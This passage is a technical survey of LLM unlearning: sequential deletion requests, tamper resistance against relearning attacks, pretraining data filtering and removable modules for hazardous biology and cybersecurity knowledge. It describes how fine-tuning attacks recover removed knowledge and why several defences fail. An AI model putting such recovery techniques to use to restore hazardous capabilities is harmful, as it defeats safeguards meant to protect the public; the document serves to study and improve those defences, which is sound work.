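Deletion requests keep arriving after a model's release, and a developer would probably process them in batches. *ICCU* (2026) lists three further requirements for this setting. The order of the requests shouldn't affect the final model, a new request shouldn't bring back what an earlier one removed, and the model shouldn't lose general ability. Retraining from scratch meets the first two because the result depends only on the data that remains.

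Approximate methods start each round from a model that previous rounds have altered. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran five TOFU deletions in sequence, using NPO with a retain loss, and compared them with the same deletions done separately. At a similar level of forgetting, the sequence reduced utility significantly more. The paper's explanation is that unlearning one subject also weakens what the model knows about similar subjects, including those in later requests, and that the later requests then change the weights more. *FIT to Forget* (2026) attributes the loss of utility to redundant requests that push the model repeatedly in the same direction, unstable training from one step to the next, and updates to too many weights. Its method filters out repetitive requests, chooses a gentler or stronger algorithm for each remaining one, and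 updates only the most relevant layers.

Preserving a model's utility across successive deletions can weaken forgetting. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* applied four consecutive deletions to MUSE's news articles. With SimNPO, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the fourth, while the forgetting score rose from 0.556 to 1.000. Adding a loss that separates forget and retain texts inside the model kept retained knowledge almost steady, from 0.423 to 0.410, but the forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604. With less weight on this loss, retained knowledge fell to 0.061.

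Some methods still work over short sequences of deletion requests. Lu and colleagues removed 400 TOFU questions and answers in five rounds of 80, and the model's word overlap with the forgotten answers stayed close to that of the retrained reference model throughout. Five rounds is an easier test than the 100 requests after which some of Xu and colleagues' models could no longer recover. A developer could avoid the accumulated damage by returning to the original model each time and unlearning all the requests so far together, but would then have to keep the original weights and the data people had asked to delete.

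### The largest models tested

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, note that most studies have used models of about 7 billion parameters because academic laboratories can afford to train them. They ran standard methods on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but NPO ran out of memory on the 70-billion-parameter version, even with eight H200 processors. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for a model of that size. The eight processors together have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves too little room for the copy of the original model that NPO also uses.

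Suriyakumar and colleagues avoided this by leaving the large model's weights unchanged and correcting its answers with two 13-billion-parameter assistants, one trained on the forget set and one on the retain set. On TOFU, this method came close to the retrained reference on forgetting and had higher utility (about 62% against 45%). Neither this method nor the similar correction by Cong and colleagues offers any protection once the weights are public.

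Shkabrii and colleagues unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3-70B. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to guessing, while accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.2 points. These are plain multiple-choice scores, so they don't show whether a model of this size retains more hidden knowledge than a smaller one.

Llama-3-70B came out in April 2024. Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 14 times as many, but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots don't publish the size of their models.

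## Making unlearning survive further training

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control how other people fine-tune it. Whether the removed knowledge stays removed then depends on the unlearning's *tamper resistance*, the amount of further training it withstands before the knowledge returns. Researchers have tried to increase tamper resistance by simulating fine-tuning during unlearning, by changing weights or hidden-state directions that later training is unlikely to restore, and by training a new copy on the unlearned model's outputs. Several of these defences looked strong at first but proved weaker under longer or more varied fine-tuning.

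### Rehearsing the attack

TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates an attacker during training. An inner loop fine-tunes the model to recover the forgotten material, and an outer loop adjusts the weights so that the model would still be uncertain about the answers after that fine-tuning.

Sharpness-aware training replaces the simulated attacker with the most damaging small change to the weights:

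minimise over θ: [largest forget loss(θ + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ r] + λ × retain loss(θ)

θ is the list of weights, δ is a change to them, and r is the largest change considered. The aim is to end in a flat region, where nearby weights also produce good forgetting. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* that this made unlearning significantly more robust to relearning and jailbreak prompts.

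Suppose that moving the weights a distance x raises the forget loss by 50x² in an ordinary unlearned model and by 0.5x² in a flat one. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the ordinary model and by only 0.005 in the flat one, but a move of 1 raises the flat model's loss by 0.5 too. Flatness means an attacker has to train for longer, but it doesn't remove the knowledge from the model.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's hidden states, rather than its weights, to elicit the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to resist it. RepNoise pushes the model's hidden states towards noise on text it should forget. Invariance training (ILU) adds a penalty intended to keep the forgetting stable when someone fine-tunes the model on other tasks.

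Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested sharpness-aware training and RepNoise on small models with 40 and 500 steps of relearning. Both defences weakened considerably in the longer runs. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, combined sharpness-aware training with NPO on questions about historical events. Relearning raised the share of forgotten questions the model could answer from 15% to 58%. They say they couldn't get the combination to work on their data, despite a small search over settings. The model's general replies had already become much worse, so the 58% is weak evidence of how a well-tuned version would perform.

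### Moving the weights far away

If a small change in weights can turn an unlearned model back into the original, a developer might try to move its weights further away. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tested this in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), using image classifiers small enough that they could also retrain one from scratch without the forget set, as a reference. One forget set consisted of 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, chosen because a model recognises typical aeroplanes whether or not it trained on them. The reference classified the unusual pictures correctly just under half the time.

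Several standard methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about the reference model's level. Ten passes of fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised that accuracy to nearly 100%, while the reference model's barely changed. Adding TAR to an unlearned model did not make it more resistant to this recovery. TAR was designed for language models, so it may work better on them.

The methods that resisted best had moved the weights furthest from the original. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried to increase the distance directly. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the model by fine-tuning it on the retain set. Because a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, noise of that size moves the whole model a distance of about 67. Another method puts the distance in the loss:

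loss = retain loss − λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖

where θ₀ is the original list of weights. Both were much more resistant than earlier methods, including when the attacker also had 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures. They also had some of the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

Distance predicts much less in language models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, point out that random damage can also move a model a long way. They argue that it matters more which weights change. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is

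gradient for wᵢⱼ = (gradient for output i) × xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activity of input j. If an input is active on forget text and silent on retain text, fine-tuning on retain text can't change the weights attached to it. A deletion made there should last, at least until the attacker obtains some forget text and activates the input again.

Their score, the *forget–retain alignment gap*, measures whether an update falls on such weights. A weight's forget importance is its size multiplied by its input's activity on forget text and divided by the activity on retain text. Retain importance uses the inverse ratio. The gap is

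cos(forget importance, squared update) − cos(retain importance, squared update)

The method, forget–retain pruning (FRP), zeroes the weights that matter most to the forget set and can optionally spare those that matter to the retain set. The table shows results on TOFU for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over three forget-set sizes. The attacker fine-tuned the model on both forget and retain data. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete exactly when given the beginning.

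| Method | Distance moved | Extraction strength after unlearning | After relearning | Utility after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | – | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.651 |
| NPO | 1.5 | 0.082 | 0.281 | 0.664 |
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.054 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
| Selective pruning | 191.9 | 0.187 | 0.443 | 0.618 |
| FRP, without the retain penalty | 182.2 | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.570 |

Selective pruning, an older method that removes whole neurons, moved the model over 100 times as far as NPO did, yet the model regained more. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for the alignment gap and −0.36 for distance. Without the FRP models, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

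The alignment gap is less useful for comparing methods that change every weight slightly. Among those methods, RMU has the highest average gap at both model sizes, but models unlearned with it also regain the most forgotten knowledge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap mainly distinguishes pruning from these methods.

Pruning also harms the model's general abilities. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, FRP lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retain text didn't restore it. But 42.9% is still far above guessing, and accuracy on MMLU dropped from 78.8% to 66.8%.

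### Changing the less prominent directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, investigated why relearning undoes unlearning. They ran the forget set through Llama-3.1-8B and used principal component analysis to rank directions by how much the MLP activity varied along them. A few *dominant* directions accounted for most of the variation, and many *minor* ones accounted for the rest. Gradient ascent and other unlearning methods mostly changed the activity along the dominant directions. Relearning reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, while changes along the minor directions survived much better.

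The dominant directions carry patterns that many texts share, so almost any related text produces a strong, consistent training signal along them. Using a linear approximation of training, Xiao and colleagues derive

share recovered along direction k ≈ 1 − e^(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along the direction, T the number of relearning steps and c a constant. Suppose a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time relearning has restored 95% of the change along the dominant direction, it has restored only 3% along the minor one. To reach 95% there, the attacker would need 100 times as many steps. The formula therefore predicts a delay. A further argument in their analysis is that gradients along minor directions tend to cancel out across a batch of examples, which would make the change hard to reverse even with unlimited steps.

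*Minor component unlearning* (MCU) subtracts the average direction and the leading principal components before it computes the forget loss:

P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, vₖ⟩ vₖ

Here h is the internal activity, and the sum is over the directions vₖ to be removed. The forget loss then uses P(h), so lowering it requires little change to the dominant directions. MCU works with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a loss that rotates each MLP output until it is perpendicular to the original. Developers can also combine MCU with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradient instead of the loss.

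Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test, fine-tuning on four-fifths of the forgotten facts. The table gives accuracy on the remaining fifth before and after fine-tuning. "Years" is Deeb and Roger's set of dates for twentieth-century events.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
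| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With both | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU alone helped only a little. Adding MCU to CIR lowered the final scores by another three to nine points and left MMLU within a point of its score under CIR alone. On the cybersecurity questions, adding MCU cut the rise in score during relearning from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that difference is because the combined method started from a higher score.

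The choice of directions seems to matter. When Xiao and colleagues left out 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, the final cybersecurity score was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. They also added sharpness-aware training to the same losses, but it helped inconsistently and often reduced utility.

### Distilling into a damaged copy

All these methods start from weights that once held the knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested how much this starting point matters. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English text alone. The goal was to remove the first model's knowledge of Korean. They then trained two students to copy the reference model's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights, and the other from random weights.

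Both students matched the reference almost perfectly. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, the student that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the reference, while the student that started from random weights relearned it at about the reference's speed. The result was similar for small models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. This faster relearning is a serious problem for every method that trains only on outputs.

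*Distillation* trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. A developer without a retrained reference can use an unlearned model as the teacher. If the teacher's outputs no longer connect Lena Marwick with Bergen, a student that starts from random weights has no old connection to revive. Lee and colleagues made teachers with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model maximally uncertain on forget text. Each student resisted relearning much better than its teacher. The improvement was smaller for a student whose RMU teacher could still do some multiplication and had lost much of its ability to add, because a student also copies its teacher's faults.

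Training from random weights costs almost as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore propose UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), which only partly erases the unlearned weights before distillation:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus a small random number. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the student then takes longer to retrain. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the amount of computation. For arithmetic, the benefit was meaningful only when α was at least 0.55.

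At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires judging every document. This is good evidence that distillation can remove knowledge, but only for small models trained on two sharply different kinds of material.

The results on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, are less impressive. Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. This improved resistance to seven kinds of relearning on WMDP but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. They suspect that the model wasn't repaired enough, since the distillation text was only 0.015% of the size of the original pretraining data. A company that already plans to distil a large model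 into a cheaper one could unlearn first at little extra cost, but for anyone else, 60% of the cost of pretraining is still prohibitive.

### A refusal that was hard to undo

Singh and colleagues obtained strong resistance without distillation, using a method called JensUn. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions and to keep its original output probabilities on retained ones. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

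JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where M is the average of the two distributions. This measure never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 for each token, so the forget loss can't grow without limit.

JensUn also changes the model more gently at the start of training. If the model gives the first token of "No idea" a probability q, the total size of the gradient on the token scores is 2(1 − q) for ordinary refusal training and q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q) for JensUn. At q = 0.01, these are 1.98 and 0.046. Ordinary refusal training therefore changes the model sharply at the start, when the retain loss is still zero and can't counteract the change. In Singh and colleagues' runs, the model's replies never fully recovered from this damage.

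The forget set had 100 questions about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials. A question counted as forgotten only if Llama-3.2-3B failed every paraphrase of it, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The original model answered 76% of the questions by this standard. The table shows models after 400 unlearning steps and then 600 relearning steps.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning on unrelated facts | After relearning on the retain set |
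|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| Refusal training with KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With only 200 unlearning steps, JensUn's score rose to 23% after relearning on the retain set, so its resistance depends on long training. In a harder test, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the questions and answers for two of the five events, then tested it on 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 fine-tuning steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits did not recover any of the unlearned knowledge.

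These results are surprising because teaching a model a fixed refusal usually leaves the knowledge in place. The gentle gradients explain why the model stays useful, but not why relearning fails. The refusal may also have spread to neighbouring subjects. On retain questions close to the Cod Wars, one of the events the model was trained to forget, 9% of the replies were refusals or fragments of refusals.

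### Steps, learning rates and relearning text

A claim of tamper resistance is really a claim about the attacks someone tried. If A is the set of fine-tuning runs, the honest score is

recovered accuracy = highest forget-set accuracy over all runs in A

Adding runs to A can raise this number but never lower it, so a low score from a few runs is only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could recover.

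The learning rate matters as much as the number of steps. Unlearning can look resistant because the rate is too low to bring the knowledge back or so high that it ruins the model. Lee and colleagues ran each attack at several learning rates and kept the result most favorable to the attacker. Singh and colleagues searched over the number of steps but fixed the rate at 10⁻⁵, so a different rate might recover more knowledge from models unlearned with JensUn.

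The choice of relearning text can also affect how resistant a method appears. While testing their method for blocking suppressors, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a CIR model on a fifth of the forget set. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions rose only from 31.3% to 31.5%, which suggests nearly complete resistance. In Xiao and colleagues' test, which used four-fifths of the facts, CIR's score rose by 17 points. The amount of text may not be the only reason for the difference, because the first test used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the second an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

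### Stopping new learning as well

Even after perfect removal, an attacker who has the documents can train the model on them again. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make a model bad at learning a chosen subject, including material it has never seen. This goal is more ambitious than matching the retrained reference, which can learn the subject normally.

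Gradient-sealed unlearning uses the *gates* in a model's MLPs. A gate turns its input u into SiLU(u) = u ÷ (1 + e^(−u)), and the gradient that reaches the gate's weights is proportional to the slope of this function. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.0004 at u = −10. Pushing a gate's input far below zero should therefore leave almost no gradient for later training to change the gate's weights.

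The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy on a sample of the forbidden subject and notes which gates' inputs rise. Training then restarts from the original weights with an added loss,

seal loss = average of max(0, u − τ)²

over those gates, where τ is a negative threshold. The full objective also suppresses forbidden answers and protects retained ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested removal on Zephyr-7B. The attacker's texts came from different documents than the developer's. The table shows WMDP accuracy after 125 fine-tuning updates.

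| Defence | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 34.8% | 32.5% |
| NPO | 36.4% | 31.1% |
| NPO with sharpness-aware training | 38.5% | 35.6% |
| Invariance training (ILU) | 40.0% | 33.1% |
| RepNoise | 35.7% | 35.0% |
| Gradient sealing | 34.1% | 30.2% |

Gradient sealing has the lowest scores, but plain RMU scores less than a point higher on biology. Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's knowledge with only five samples, so this attack, which used a single low learning rate, was probably too weak to distinguish durable defences from fragile ones.

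The test of new learning used models that had never been trained on 20 of TOFU's authors. The attacker fine-tuned on 200 questions about these authors, while the developer had 200 different questions about them. After five passes, extraction strength on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was 12.4% with sealing, compared with 16.3% without it. Sealing gave no protection on Qwen3.5-9B, where extraction strength was 92.9% with sealing and 90.9% without. When the developer had the attacker's exact questions, the score for the sealed Qwen model fell to 45.1%. But over ten passes, the attacker could still reach 96.1% while keeping at least 90% of the model's utility.

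Sealing only partly closed the gates. On Qwen3.5-2B, it reduced the average size of their slopes by about 23% on the attacker's text and 11% on retain text, so most of the gradient still reached the weights.

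## Keeping knowledge out or separate during pretraining

The methods described so far all start from a model that has already learned the unwanted material. A developer who decides before pretraining can instead filter that material out of the training data. This gives the same kind of model as the retrained reference, one trained from scratch without the material, except for whatever the filter misses. The developer can also train on everything but confine what the model learns from the sensitive material to weights that are easy to delete later.

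### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach them that knowledge by fine-tuning. For the filter, a language model drew up a blocklist from the 24,453 scientific documents in WMDP's biology forget set. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post. A plain text search accepts any document with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the collection. A small classifier then scores the rest and rejects those above a threshold, so an article that merely mentions pathogens can stay. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train a model.

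In the main training stage, on 500 billion tokens, O'Brien and colleagues filtered with the blocklist alone, dropping every document it flagged (8.42% of the total). They compared the blocklist alone with the blocklist plus the classifier only in a final stage, on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of those documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. They trained the filtered models on some documents twice to keep the amount of training equal.

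A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues discarded questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at about chance. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, but not as badly as models protected by *circuit breaking*, which trains small LoRA matrices to turn the hidden states on hazardous text at right angles to their original directions. Filtering caused no visible loss of ability outside biology. However, the unfiltered model was fairly weak, because O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions.

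The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, which is consistent with their never having learned the knowledge.

In absolute terms, 10,000 training steps is still not much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a longer one would cost an attacker very little. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power.

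### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not. The extra danger may be limited when the answer is that easy to look up, because someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model.

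Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model protected it against both routes and made it more resistant to worked examples and to perturbations of its hidden states. But no combination of defenses withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing documents containing false biology into the final stage of training. This often raised the model's score on hazardous questions, perhaps because the model learned enough about the subject from the false documents to exploit clues in the questions.

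Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that these models were not consistently harder to fine-tune towards harmful behaviour. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, while a model can be toxic without such knowledge.

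### What filters miss and what they remove by mistake

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier finds 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Raising the classifier's threshold would remove fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones.

A classifier that does well on test documents may do badly on real training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on artificial documents but too expensive to run on everything, so it checked only what a smaller classifier had flagged. Filtering with both slightly raised the model's score on hazardous questions,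 while filtering with the smaller classifier alone lowered it from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the smaller classifier removed a third of the model's margin over chance, with no significant loss on harmless tests. However, the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and the experiment didn't include fine-tuning attacks.

Removing single words or passages can reduce the waste. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. They first labelled tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features in a sparse autoencoder, then trained a less compute-intensive classifier on those labels. In the stricter of two versions, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and excluded the model's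 predictions at that position from the training loss. This harmed knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same damage to medical knowledge.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the full training compute after token removal, but 1/30 after document filtering. Both fractions shrank as model size increased. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

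They then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until each matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU, while the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. The choice between the two filters therefore mattered more here than the choice between document filtering and unlearning.

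A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even if it knows nothing about that subject. After brief refusal training, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't let it apply different rules to two subjects it had never learned.

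### Selective gradient masking

All these filters depend on finding the unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking, tolerates mistakes better because it trains on the unwanted text too. It is a variant of *gradient routing*, which uses the label on each piece of training data to decide which weights may learn from it. For a 254-million-parameter model of Wikipedia from which they wanted to remove biology, the procedure was:

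1. In every layer, reserve one of the 32 attention heads (the units that make up the attention part) and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.
2. On text labelled as biology, let the whole model make its predictions, but set the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero, so that only the reserved weights learn.
3. On a sample of text labelled as something else, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
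4. On all remaining text, train every weight normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Suppose the model's score for "Bergen" after Lena Marwick's name is g + r, where g comes from the general weights and r from the reserved ones. Training on her biography raises the score from 0 to 4. Ordinary training might raise g and r by 2 each, and deleting the reserved weights would then leave a score of 2. With masking, r rises to 4 while g stays at 0, so the deletion returns the score to 0. If an unlabelled copy of the biography appears later in training, the model already predicts "Bergen" well, so the loss is small and g changes little.

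Real models show a similar effect, called *absorption*. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove Spanish. Relative to the size of the weights, unlabelled Spanish text produced larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the others, even though nothing prevented it from changing the others.

To measure how much Spanish still leaked into the general weights, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 0.7%, while a filter that missed the same text would leak all of it. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The method reduced general ability somewhat. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the final model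 was about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data that had completed 80% of its training.

Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia to compare selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Masking required the equivalent of 5–6% more computation. The team then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

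| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The difference from RMU is large, but the lead over the weak filter is small and may come from the model's slightly lower general ability. When Shilov and colleagues started the weak filter's run from a less trained model with the same general loss, the two curves met in the later stages. The models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so all these results concern how well the models predict text.

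### Removable modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each subject to every MLP:

MLP output = core output + m₁ × (module 1) + m₂ × (module 2) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In an 800-million-parameter model, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Text on one of these subjects always trained its own module, but it also trained the core half of the time. This weakens the separation in exchange for better performance when the module is on.

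With four modules, one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model. Roland and colleagues compared five of them with five models trained separately on filtered data, and found nearly the same performance on both the retained and the removed subjects. Fine-tuning the models to recover the removed knowledge mostly reversed an unlearning method applied after training, but had much less effect on GRAM. However, this attack used only about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

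The *compute ratio* is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict a subject as well as the model being tested. When half of the training data was unlabeled, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, so GRAM removed more. Even 0.60 is far from zero, but much of any scientific paper is ordinary English, which a model can predict without knowing the subject. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous facts remain.

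GRAM stayed close to filtering at all seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and performance on removed subjects fell further behind the ordinary model's as size increased. Roland and colleagues ran the two largest sizes only once each. They caution that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than smaller ones. They also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

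### Deciding early or late

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to training compute. But if a developer later finds that the filter missed something important, the reliable remedy is to pretrain again. Unlearning lets the developer choose the target at any time, but the removal is less durable.

With selective gradient masking and GRAM, the developer has to choose the sensitive subjects before training but can then keep a full version of the model for vetted users and release another without the sensitive weights. A developer who filters the data can get similar flexibility by training LoRA matrices on the missing subject afterwards. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, this worked as well as GRAM when all the data had labels, but performance dropped when several sets of matrices were active together.

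These methods help little if Lena Marwick asks for her biography to be removed after training. Filtering can't remove a document the model has already learned, and deleting a virology module wouldn't delete her birthplace. Roland and colleagues describe concurrent work by Ghosal and others that uses sparse masks to place many individual facts in removable weights, though it was tested at only one model size. The developer would still have to give her biography its own mask before she asked. For most such requests, the developer must still choose between retraining and unlearning. Separation during pretraining might help indirectly, since Wybitul and colleagues found that it made later unlearning less damaging.

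All these methods have difficulty with abilities that draw on harmless text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, trained on English documents with occasional French phrases, picked up some basic French. A filter that removed only French documents would have missed those phrases. In other cases, the model may combine permitted facts, so there is no forbidden passage to find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two open questions: whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data, and how this changes with model size.

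### What laboratories say they do

By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. OpenAI had said that it reused GPT-4o's filters to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the data for its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

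OpenAI's more recent statements are less specific. In its description of training data, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a data-processing pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, refers to "safety filtering" and the removal of illegal content, but doesn't name any hazardous subject or give the amount of data removed.

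Anthropic helped develop GRAM, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that no production model uses it and that perhaps none ever will. Anthropic describes its data cleaning for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 only in general terms, as including deduplication and classification. The two models share the same weights, but Fable, the public version, has additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos, the restricted version, does not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, published in September, describes the same arrangement.
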